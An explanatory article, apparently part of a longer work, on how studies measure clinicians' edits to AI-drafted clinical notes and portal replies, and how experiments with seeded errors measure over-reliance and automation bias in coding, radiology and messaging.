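Long notes contain more text to change than short ones, so researchers often divide the edit distance by the length of the longer text. This normalised distance runs from 0% for identical texts to 100%. A simpler measure is the share of the draft's words that remain in the final text.

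Take the draft "No chest pain. Mild cough for three days. Takes aspirin daily." One clinician deletes the word "No". Another swaps the first and last sentences. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the measures are:

| Edit | Edit distance in words | Normalised | Draft words kept | Clinical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "No" | 1 | 1/11 = 9% | 10/11 = 91% | Reversed |
| Swap two sentences | 6 | 6/11 = 55% | 11/11 = 100% | Unchanged |

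The first edit gives the patient a symptom they don't have, but its normalised distance in a 200-word note would be only 0.5%. The second doesn't change the clinical meaning but has six times the distance, because the program counts three substituted words at the start and three at the end. The share of words kept handles the swap better, but only if the program matches each word anywhere in the note. If the words also have to stay in order, the share falls to 5/11, or 45%.

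The measured amount of editing also depends on the unit. Replacing "pain" with the medical term "myalgia" takes five character edits, while changing 5 mg to 50 mg takes one. Some studies use ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores, including *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, a pilot with 64 pairs of notes. The swapped draft would score 100% on single words and 80% on pairs of neighbouring words.

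The share of words kept also leaves out everything the clinician adds. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors deleted 2,274 of the 44,589 words in 248 drafts, keeping about 95%. They also added 18,140 words, equal to 41% of the drafts' length. A vendor could truthfully report that doctors kept almost all of the drafted text, even though they still had a lot to type.

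### The note pairs at Irvine

The largest published collection of real edits comes from the University of California, Irvine, whose outpatient clinics began piloting AI scribes from two vendors in late 2023. The scribes draft up to four sections of a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan. Clinicians choose which sections to insert, then edit and sign them. Several papers from 2026 analyse these notes, but their data overlap, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

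*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 pairs of sections. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences (about 3.4 per section), replaced 52,542 (about 0.8) and inserted 165,939 (about 2.6).

These counts depend on how the program matches sentences. It scores the similarity of draft and final sentences out of 100 and pairs those that score at least 75. Pairs that score 97 or more count as equal, and the rest count as replacements. If a clinician rewrites a sentence enough that it scores below 75, the program records one dropped sentence and one inserted sentence, which partly explains why replacements are the rarest of the three.

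The upper threshold could hide serious changes. A common similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two sentences. If the researchers used such a score, deleting "no" from any sentence longer than about 50 characters would still give a score above 97, and the program would classify the two versions as equal.

Zhou and colleagues started with 98,311 pairs and excluded more than a third because the final text was empty or the clinician's specialty was missing. An empty final section probably means the clinician didn't use the draft at all. Excluding such drafts makes sense in a study of wording, but it removes the most complete rejections from the data.

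Clinicians edit some sections of a note more than others, and the ranking of sections depends on how editing is measured. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted everyday medical terms such as "high blood pressure" in 71,173 pairs of sections.

| Section | Everyday terms deleted per section | Share of the draft's everyday terms deleted |
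|---|---|---|
| History of the present illness | 18.75 | 43.5% |
| Assessment and plan | 13.24 | 34.7% |
| Results | 5.26 | 73.1% |
| Physical exam | 3.43 | 59.4% |

Clinicians made the most deletions in the history and the fewest in the physical exam, but they deleted the largest share of terms from the results and the smallest share from the assessment and plan. Results sections contain few terms, so a handful of deletions removes most of them.

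Clinicians seldom replaced the everyday terms with medical ones. The matching clinical term, such as "hypertension", appeared in the same section for only 1.2% of the deletions. Clinical terms fell by 29.1% overall, slightly more than the 28.1% for everyday terms, which suggests that clinicians were mainly cutting text. However, Cho and colleagues do not mention excluding sections whose final text was empty. If they included those sections, every unused draft would count as a total deletion. This could explain why terms fell by more than a quarter in their study, while the average length rose slightly, from 205 words to 210, in a related Irvine sample that left out empty sections.

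### Three editing profiles

Cho and colleagues also grouped the 207 clinicians who had more than ten sections each. They used k-means, an algorithm that sorts people into a preset number of groups by similarity, and set the number at three.

- **Moderate editors:** 175 clinicians, who removed about 16 everyday terms on average and left 5.5% of sections without a change.
- **High-intensity editors:** 28 clinicians, who removed about 133 terms and left 1.7% of sections without a change.
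- **Minimal editors:** 4 clinicians, who changed nothing in any section.

The algorithm would have returned three groups whatever the data looked like, so the grouping isn't evidence that clinicians fall into three natural types. It also used changes in terminology instead of edit distance, so a clinician who corrects a dose but leaves the number of medical terms the same could count as having changed nothing.

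Long drafts may partly explain why the high-intensity group was classified that way. These clinicians removed 133 everyday terms, but the average draft note contained only about 108, so their drafts must have been longer than average. Measuring the share of terms removed instead of the number would have better separated editing habits from draft length.

### What clinicians add and take out

Editing can introduce problems into a draft as well as fix them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections for 251 terms that may judge or blame a patient. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections. Clinicians introduced a new term in 5,453 sections and removed one in 3,307.

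The method can't distinguish stigmatising uses of a word from harmless ones. It counts "control" and "failure", for example, which also occur in "blood pressure control" and "heart failure". Two words, "states" and "apparently", account for about three quarters of the net increase in mentions. Both can cast doubt on what a patient says, but "the patient states" is also a stock phrase in medical notes. Less ambiguous terms also became more common. "Refused" appeared 167 times in the final text but was not among the 30 most frequent terms in the drafts. Stigmatising language therefore probably did increase, but by less than the totals. The comparison includes no notes written without AI, so it doesn't show that AI scribes lead to more stigmatising notes.

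Clinicians also tended to make the drafts less certain. In the hedging study, replaced wording made 3,440 sections more tentative and 2,516 more definite. The most frequent change was from "likely" to "possibly", which can matter to the next doctor.

For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues had eight people read 713 edited passages from 200 Irvine notes and label what the edits were about. The passages contained 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

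In total, 7.2% of passages had a label for language and style, a category that covered politeness and degree of certainty. This figure understates how much editing is stylistic, because the scheme had no label for shortening or reordering text, both of which the researchers describe as recurring patterns.

Clinicians themselves put more weight on style. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), members of the same group interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians who used a scribe. Twenty-six mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 adding detail for their specialty, 25 billing and legal requirements, and 17 correcting inaccuracies. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", for legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. A neurosurgeon added the weeks of physical therapy that insurers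 want to see before approving an operation.

Some edits also add facts the AI could not have known, such as a new laboratory result or a conversation outside the recording. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one such "ungrounded" edit. Most of the researchers worked at Abridge, a scribe vendor, and the estimate comes from real edits to its drafts in a collection of 30,000 visits.

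They propose classifying each edit by whether it changes clinical content, whether the AI's input supports the change, and whether it reflects a general standard or one clinician's taste. A clinical correction that the input supports is good evidence of an AI error, but an edit that adds a new blood result is not, even if it adds a whole paragraph. The distinction also matters to companies that want to train models on edits. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on unfiltered edits, the models produced more unsupported statements. A language model had simulated those edits, because real ones aren't publicly available.

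### Measured edits and clinicians' own estimates

Asking clinicians how much they edited is much easier than saving and comparing texts. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which clinicians rated 494 notes. They said that 84% of the notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, including 21% that needed none.

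The 494 notes that clinicians rated are about 2% of the more than 25,600 that the scribe produced in the pilot, and they may not be typical. "A quarter of the note" is also vague because it doesn't specify whether to count added text as well as deletions. The emergency doctors who deleted 5% of their drafts but added 41% could have answered that they changed either more or less than a quarter.

The same pilot gives a reason to distrust self-reports. Before it, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. But in the record system's log, after-hours work among frequent users fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which wasn't statistically significant. The survey covered everyone and the log figure covered only frequent users, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

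Clinicians may judge how much they edit better than how much time they save. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot that measured errors and edits, reports that clinicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words, and less than 22% in three quarters of notes. That is close to the Hawaiian estimate. The Irvine percentages look much higher, but they count only certain terms and pool all sections, so a few long, heavily cut drafts can dominate them.

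### Draft replies to patients

Some American hospitals use language models to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. Stanford tested this in July and August 2023 with GPT-4, which is now long outdated. Each message came with two buttons, "start with draft" and "start blank reply". Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked "start with draft".

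When a draft was available, the 162 clinicians used it for an average of 20% of their replies, with each clinician weighted equally. Across all 9,621 of these replies, the rate was about 14%. Clinicians reported a lighter workload, but the time from opening a message to sending the reply didn't change significantly.

A click on "start with draft" shows only how the clinician began the reply. A clinician who clicks it and then deletes every word counts as a user, just like one who sends the draft unchanged, but one who reads the draft, takes a useful idea from it and starts a blank reply doesn't count.

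Use was similarly low in later pilots. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, most of which had people judge replies in simulated settings. In one live pilot, clinicians used 12% of drafts. In another, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but 17 nurses had joined the physicians by then, which may explain part of the rise. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

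In a randomised study in the same review, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and change the substance, so even when they kept a high share of the text, most of it could be pleasantries. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that use was low in live pilots and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending.

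### The Dartmouth estimate of editing work

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated editing work by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. No one edited the drafts, although Dartmouth's news article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, can give that impression when it describes a physician who "replaced" the AI's dietary advice with a question about pregnancy. Nearly all of the 146,000 conversations mentioned in the article were used to train models, and the test sets contained 100 to 300 messages each.

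A specially trained language model searched the draft for the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply. Content in both texts counts as a match, content only in the reply as an expected addition, and content only in the draft as an expected deletion. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the reply that the draft already contains. Their harmonic mean is the "edit-F1".

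The best commercial model tested, the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an edit-F1 of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that such a model would reduce clinicians' edits by about a quarter. In an example of this reduction with similar proportions, a draft makes 20 points and the clinician wants to make 9, of which the draft contains 4.

- Editing the draft takes 16 deletions and 5 additions, or 21 edits.
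- Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply takes 20 deletions and 9 additions, or 29 edits.
- Starting from a blank page takes 9 additions.

The 21 edits are 28% fewer than 29, and the edit-F1 is also 0.28. But the 29 edits include deleting the whole draft, which clinicians don't have to do to ignore it. Starting from a blank page would take 9 edits, so using the draft more than doubles the number. Deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one, though, and if deletions took no time, the draft would save 4 of the 9 additions, or 44%. A score of 0.26 could therefore mean a useful saving or a loss of time, depending on how long clinicians take to read the draft and remove what they don't want. According to Dartmouth, the team has not yet studied actual editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that physicians would have to edit less than 30% of a draft for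 it to bring a substantial benefit.

The low score is also weaker evidence against the AI than it seems, because clinicians answer the same message in different ways. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average edit-F1 was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's score. Many clinicians would send a sensible draft that they wouldn't have written themselves, but the method counts every difference as an edit, so it probably overstates how much they would change in practice. Its advantage is that the AI can't have influenced the replies used for comparison, whereas a clinician editing a real draft may keep a sentence simply because it is already there.

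### Why the size of an edit is hard to interpret

Edit distance is zero both when a clinician closely reads a perfect draft and when a clinician signs a faulty draft without reading it. Even careful clinicians may start signing drafts unread. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics (2026) that nobody would be fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

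An experiment at New York University shows that one summary can be edited less than another and still contain more errors afterwards. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had ten junior doctors edit two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays. Physicians had written one during the patient's care, and a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the other. The editors didn't know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

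They edited 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, measured by normalised edit distance in characters. Without the physicians' text as a baseline, 31.5% would look like a poor result for the AI. The researchers also used a language model to turn each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. By this measure, editing changed the meaning of the AI text by 2.4% and that of the physicians' text by 4.9%, so most edits affected wording more than content. But the measure covers the whole summary, so it might barely change if a single "no" were missing, even though that could reverse a clinical finding.

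Senior doctors then compared the edited summaries and found the AI versions more complete but slightly more prone to confabulations (false statements). The physicians' version had fewer confabulations in 26% of the 200 comparisons, the AI version had fewer in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing of the AI drafts as a sign that those drafts were better. They may have been better overall, but the editors also left more false statements in them. The three-minute limit probably contributed, and most of the differences were minor.

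Heavy editing doesn't prove that a draft was bad, either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study with simulated patients, physicians reviewed notes written by an AI system called g-AMIE. They often shortened the notes or cut the justifications for possible diagnoses. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits, including in the diagnoses and treatment plans. The physicians may still have had good reason to want shorter notes, but the size of their edits was a poor measure of clinical errors.

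As with suggested codes, researchers first have to know what was wrong with the draft. They can ask experts to look for errors in the draft, or deliberately insert errors in draft replies and count how many clinicians leave in the replies they send.

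## Testing reliance with suggestions known to be wrong

In the earlier example of two coders who each accept 80 of 100 suggestions, one accepts exactly the 80 right ones, while the other accepts 64 right and 16 wrong. Two rates tell them apart:

over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

under-reliance rate = right suggestions turned down / right suggestions shown.

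The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are both 0% for the first coder. For the second, over-reliance is 16/20, or 80%, and under-reliance is 16/80, or 20%. The second coder accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, 80%, which is what we would expect from someone who didn't read them.

The acceptance rate combines the two. If a share p of the suggestions is right, then

acceptance rate = p × (1 − under-reliance rate) + (1 − p) × over-reliance rate.

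This equation has two unknowns. When 80% of suggestions are correct and coders accept 80% of all suggestions, the over-reliance rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. A study also has to report both the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, because a coder can avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything or under-reliance by accepting everything.

When measuring reliance on a pick list, ignored suggestions count as rejected. But if the coder ignores a correct suggestion, then finds the same code through search and saves it, the record is still correct, so counting the case as under-reliance would be misleading.

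### Asking for the user's own answer first

Researchers who record the user's answer before showing the AI's, as in the study of ear images, can also measure reliance in the cases where only the user or only the AI was right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance covers decisions in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
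- Relative self-reliance covers decisions in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 exam-style questions each. For each question, the physicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 (64.6%) where their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

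Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support. But the physicians judged the support themselves, and those already leaning towards the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously, so the experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the switches.

A decision could show whether a physician would resist bad advice only if the AI was wrong and the physician was right, which was true of just 48 of the 736 decisions. A study will produce fewer such cases as the AI improves. This is the main reason to use seeded errors, which researchers deliberately place in the output.

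The measured rate of automation bias also depends on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, bad advice moved them from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of 7%. The rate would be higher if the denominator excluded assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, since bad advice could not have caused this error in those cases. Good advice corrected a wrong estimate 29 times, so on this threshold the AI did slightly more harm than good.

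Asking coders to write down their own codes before they see any suggestions also changes what the study measures, because they must read the record. The study can then show whether coders abandon their own judgement, but not whether they would skip reading the record if the suggestions were there from the start.

In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues had 47 first-year medical students write a note on a simulated patient, read an AI scribe's note on the same consultation, and submit a combined version. The AI note had little effect on quality. Talwalkar and colleagues say this may be because the students had to form their own judgement first, whereas a clinician with a scribe starts from the AI's draft.

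### Taking the right label off the list

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested a task similar to diagnosis coding, without asking participants for their own answer before showing them suggestions. The participants were 14 third- or fourth-year medical students and 4 medical graduates, drawn from nine American institutions. Each worked for about eight hours in total and was paid $20 an hour.

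The participants labelled hospital notes for research. They marked each piece of text that names a clinical concept (a "span") and then picked the matching concept from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. For example, in the note "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc", "carbo" is the cancer drug carboplatin and "dc" means stopping the drug, though elsewhere it can mean discharging the patient. Clinical coders also have to find what needs a code and choose between similar entries, but they don't label every mention, and they have to follow payment rules.

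Before starting, participants had a half-hour briefing and practised on eight short passages with feedback. The practice material contained errors about as often as the real task, so participants could learn how far to trust the software.

In the first stage, users marked a span of text. The software then showed six users a list of ten possible labels, seven users a weakened list, and five users no list. Levy and colleagues weakened the list by removing the right label in a quarter of the cases where the text didn't match the vocabulary word for word. They then counted how often users searched for a label themselves.

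| | Right label on both lists | Right label on neither list | Right label only on the normal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the normal list | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Users with the weakened list | 17% | 82% | 73% |

Users were good at noticing when the software could not find the right label. When neither list contained it, they searched more than 80% of the time and found about as many right labels as the group without a list. They searched only 73% of the time when the researchers had removed a label that the software would normally have found. In those cases they correctly labelled an average of 53% of the items, compared with 76% in the other two groups.

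Levy and colleagues conclude that users searched according to whether they expected the software to know the answer. Another possible reason is that similar labels stay on the list when the right one is removed. For "echo", some users settled for "ultrasonography" when they should have searched for "echocardiogram". Users have no near match to settle for when every label is plainly unsuitable. Under either explanation, a coder is more likely to miss an error in a familiar kind of case that the tool usually gets right.

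Either list also cut the median time to label a span from 6 seconds to 3. When the right label was missing from both lists, users with the normal list took 10 seconds, the same as those with no list.

### Filling in labels, some of them wrong

In the second stage, the software marked spans and filled in labels before the user opened the note. Users could accept each suggestion with one click, change it or delete it. The software covered 76% of the items that needed a label, and 85% of its labels were right. Levy and colleagues divided the same participants into new groups. Three participants had no suggestions, four had the standard ones, five had the standard ones with a flag for high or low confidence, and five had extra suggestions on text that shouldn't have been marked.

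Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The groups add up to 17 people, not 18. The number of extra wrong spans is 21 in the method description and 32 in the results, and the share of correct labels is 85% in one place and 81% in another. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings, but one missing participant matters in groups of three to five people.

Users accepted more than 99% of the fully correct suggestions, so under-reliance was close to zero. The median user accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. Most users accepted between 10% and 20%, but one accepted 8% and another 58%.

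An acceptance count would hardly have distinguished those two people. If 85% of the suggestions were right and both people accepted 99% of those, their overall acceptance rates would be 85% and 93%, even though the second person accepted seven times as many wrong labels.

Many of the accepted errors looked right at a glance. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten users accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a heart condition called apical ballooning. Users accepted these errors even though the screen showed each concept's category and offered a definition with a click. The confidence flags didn't help either, and users said they paid little attention to them.

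Users were worse at removing wrong spans. On average, they kept 33% of them, including one that ran across the end of a sentence ("medical conditions. Exam") and, in some cases, the word "sister", which isn't a clinical concept. The other groups worked on the same text without these suggestions, and nobody in them marked any of the wrong spans that the paper gives as examples. This is strong evidence that the software caused those errors.

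### Loss of initiative

The filled-in labels left about a quarter of the items for users to find themselves. The median user with suggestions marked 58% of these, against 74% for users without suggestions. The 74% comes from only three people, so comparing each user with their own first-stage result is more reliable. Between the stages, users without suggestions improved by an average of 4% on such items, while users with suggestions got worse by 12%. Only one user with suggestions improved.

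The gap was widest for compound terms. Users with suggestions marked a median of 31% of these terms, compared with 64% for users without suggestions. All the users without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did.

Total recall was still slightly higher with suggestions, because people working alone also overlook obvious items. The median user without suggestions missed 11% of the spans that the software would have marked and labelled correctly. Suggestions may help a hospital that wants as many correct labels as possible, but they will hurt one that relies on people to find what the software missed.

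Users didn't notice the change in their own work, and a study that relied on the exit survey would have reported the opposite of what happened. In the survey, all of them said the filled-in labels made it easier to find the remaining items. One wrote of making sure to "double check" for parts without labels, although that user's share of such items had fallen from 63% to 37%.

The time savings were modest. When a suggestion was right, users took a median of 5 seconds to confirm it, compared with 7 seconds to choose a label unaided. When it was wrong, they took an average of 5 seconds longer than users working without a suggestion. If a right label saves 2 seconds and a wrong one adds 5, suggestions save time only if more than 5/7 (71%) are right. At 85%, the saving is about one second per suggestion. Timing started when the user clicked on a suggestion, so these figures exclude the time spent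 reading the note.

Some fast users accepted suggestions in less than a second and then went back to scan the remaining text. The user with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels took almost twice as long as the median.

Levy and colleagues found no link between over-reliance and skill. The user who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had been more accurate than their group's average in the first stage, and the one who accepted 8% had been less accurate. Loss of initiative wasn't significantly correlated with earlier performance either. But a study of fewer than 20 people with similar training can't rule out a link. Users who kept more wrong spans also tended to accept more wrong labels (a rank correlation of 0.70), but only five people saw wrong spans, so this is weak evidence that some people tend to trust software more than others do.

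### Four flawed drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whole drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed AI drafts replying to 18 patient messages. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

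- a typing error in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the problem adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only 5 doctors caught the ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four errors.

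Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (7 to 9 people) sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four doctors per draft changed the text but left the error in place. A log that sorted drafts into "accepted" and "modified" would have counted these doctors as having intervened. Edit distance has the same weakness, because it would have measured their changes without showing that the error remained.

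In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their replies without a draft, so we can't tell from the results how many of the errors were due to the AI. Some doctors might have given outdated vaccination advice or misjudged the child's symptoms on their own. The results do show that review by a doctor failed to remove most of the errors, which is worrying for a hospital that depends on that review.

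### Experiments on notes, reports and images

Researchers have rarely run such tests on AI-written notes. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, says that published studies measure time and workload but not whether clinicians catch errors. Two recent studies of discharge documents illustrate this gap.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write notes on 50 cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Song and colleagues checked all 50 drafts and found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a single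 error, and the physicians had already written up the same patient that day.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised ophthalmologists and residents in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write from a template. Seventeen completed the task, using six simulated patients. The researchers kept the unedited drafts, and expert raters judged the edited versions better. The researchers did not seed the drafts with errors. Adding a few would have been easy with simulated patients and saved drafts, and would have let them report how many the physicians caught.

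Studies have tested radiologists with planted errors more often. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, planted errors in some simulated AI drafts and found that overall accuracy held steady. It compared only 30 reports written from drafts with 29 written from an ordinary template. Overall accuracy is also an imprecise measure of reliance, because accepting a planted error in one report can be offset by avoiding a mistake of one's own in another.

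The results for mammography are much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience thus gave some protection, an effect that Levy and colleagues could hardly have detected because their participants were students and recent graduates.

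No published experiment seems to have deliberately shown professional coders wrong diagnosis codes and counted how many they accepted. Levy and colleagues used the most similar task, but their participants weren't coders. The count of wrong suggestions planned for Easy-ICD would have used errors the tool made itself, not errors inserted on purpose.

Researchers could build such an experiment without much difficulty by preparing two lists for each record, identical except that one contains a plausible wrong code, and randomly assigning coders to see one or the other. Some coders will save the wrong code even when it isn't on their list. Subtracting the share who do so from the share who save it when it is on their list gives the harm done by the suggestion. The hidden alerts in Wright's trial were used in the same way to calculate the influence of the displayed ones.

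The wrong codes should resemble the tool's real mistakes. Coders can easily reject a code from the wrong chapter, but they have to read the note to reject a neighbouring code or one for a diagnosis that the doctors later ruled out. For this reason, Levy and colleagues took their wrong spans from the output of two existing programs.

### Do the results carry over to real work?

Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no consequences for being wrong, so the participants may have been less careful than a coder whose codes go on a claim. Doctors in a simulation also know that no patient will read their reply. But people at work are often tired, interrupted and behind schedule, while participants in an experiment have set aside time for the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the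 interface and how accountable people are for the result. Low stakes probably exaggerate over-reliance, but nobody has measured by how much in coding.

A related complaint is that seeded errors are far too common. In the mammography experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and in Biro's, 4 of 18 drafts contained errors. Such rates are realistic for coding tools. Yock and colleagues found that 44% of the codes their model submitted were wrong. The complaint is stronger for AI scribes, because most sentences in a draft are correct.

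Frequent errors give users more reason to distrust the tool, so people may check more carefully in the experiment than they would at work. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their simulation became less attentive because most of the drafts were fine, and that complacency grows as a tool becomes more reliable. If so, doctors who see one flawed draft in a hundred may miss an even larger share than the two thirds missed in the simulation. Dratsch's ten correct suggestions at the start have the opposite effect, because they taught the radiologists to trust the system before its suggestions got worse.

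Researchers use high error rates so that coders see enough errors without having to review too many suggestions. A coder has to review 2,000 suggestions to see 20 errors if 1% are wrong, but only 100 if 20% are wrong. One compromise is to run the study at two error rates and check whether the over-reliance rate changes.

Participants may also guess that they are being tested, and a consent form that mentions AI errors warns them to look for mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue from fictitious patients with help from a biased AI. Warning them about its errors reduced its influence on their decisions. Participants who expect wrong suggestions should therefore catch more of them than usual, so their over-reliance rate is likely to be lower than it would be in ordinary use.

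Seeding errors in routine work would answer most of these objections, but a planted code could end up on a real claim, so the software would have to hold each affected record until someone had removed the error. Levy and colleagues suggest planting occasional errors and telling users when they have accepted one, to keep them alert. That could be valuable training, but the feedback would change the behaviour the study is trying to measure, so a researcher would want to collect the results before giving any.

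These problems mostly affect the absolute rates. Comparisons between two screens or two groups within the same experiment are more reliable, because the stakes, the error rate and the participants' suspicion are the same for both. Levy's 17% is not a reliable estimate of the share of wrong codes that a hospital's coders accept, but the finding that filled-in labels made people search less carefully for other labels is more likely to hold outside the experiment.

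### Errors with nothing to accept

Suppose the software fills in K35.80 for the appendicitis patient and overlooks K52.9, the code for colitis. The coder confirms K35.80 and saves the record. The acceptance rate is 100% and the under-reliance rate is zero, since the only suggestion was right and the coder accepted it. The over-reliance rate is undefined, because the software showed no wrong suggestions. Yet the saved record is missing one of the two reference codes. None of the three measures reflects this omission, because all of them are calculated only from the suggestions shown.

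Omissions need a measure that starts from the reference codes:

missed omissions = needed codes that neither the software nor the coder supplied / needed codes that the software didn't supply.

In Levy's study, the median user with suggestions missed 42% of the items that the software had left out. Users without suggestions missed 26% of the same items. This comparison is needed because some items are easy to overlook with or without AI.

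*For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other fields, explains that omissions in a draft note may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to recognise what is absent. This is plausible, but Biro's results don't clearly support it. The reply that ignored the child's ketoacidosis was mainly an omission, and five doctors caught it. No more than seven caught any one of the other errors, even the visible misspelling of the drug name.

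Omissions are a large part of the problem with AI scribes, but estimates of their share of errors vary widely. The share was 54 to 86% in earlier audits and 23.1% in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts. Of the 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand about the same cases, 21 left out the same item, and the study infers that the missing details weren't very important. But the physicians who wrote the other 15 notes had thought the item worth recording. The useful test is whether the item also appears in the same physician's edited version of the AI draft. If it doesn't, using the draft led the physician to leave out a fact they knew.

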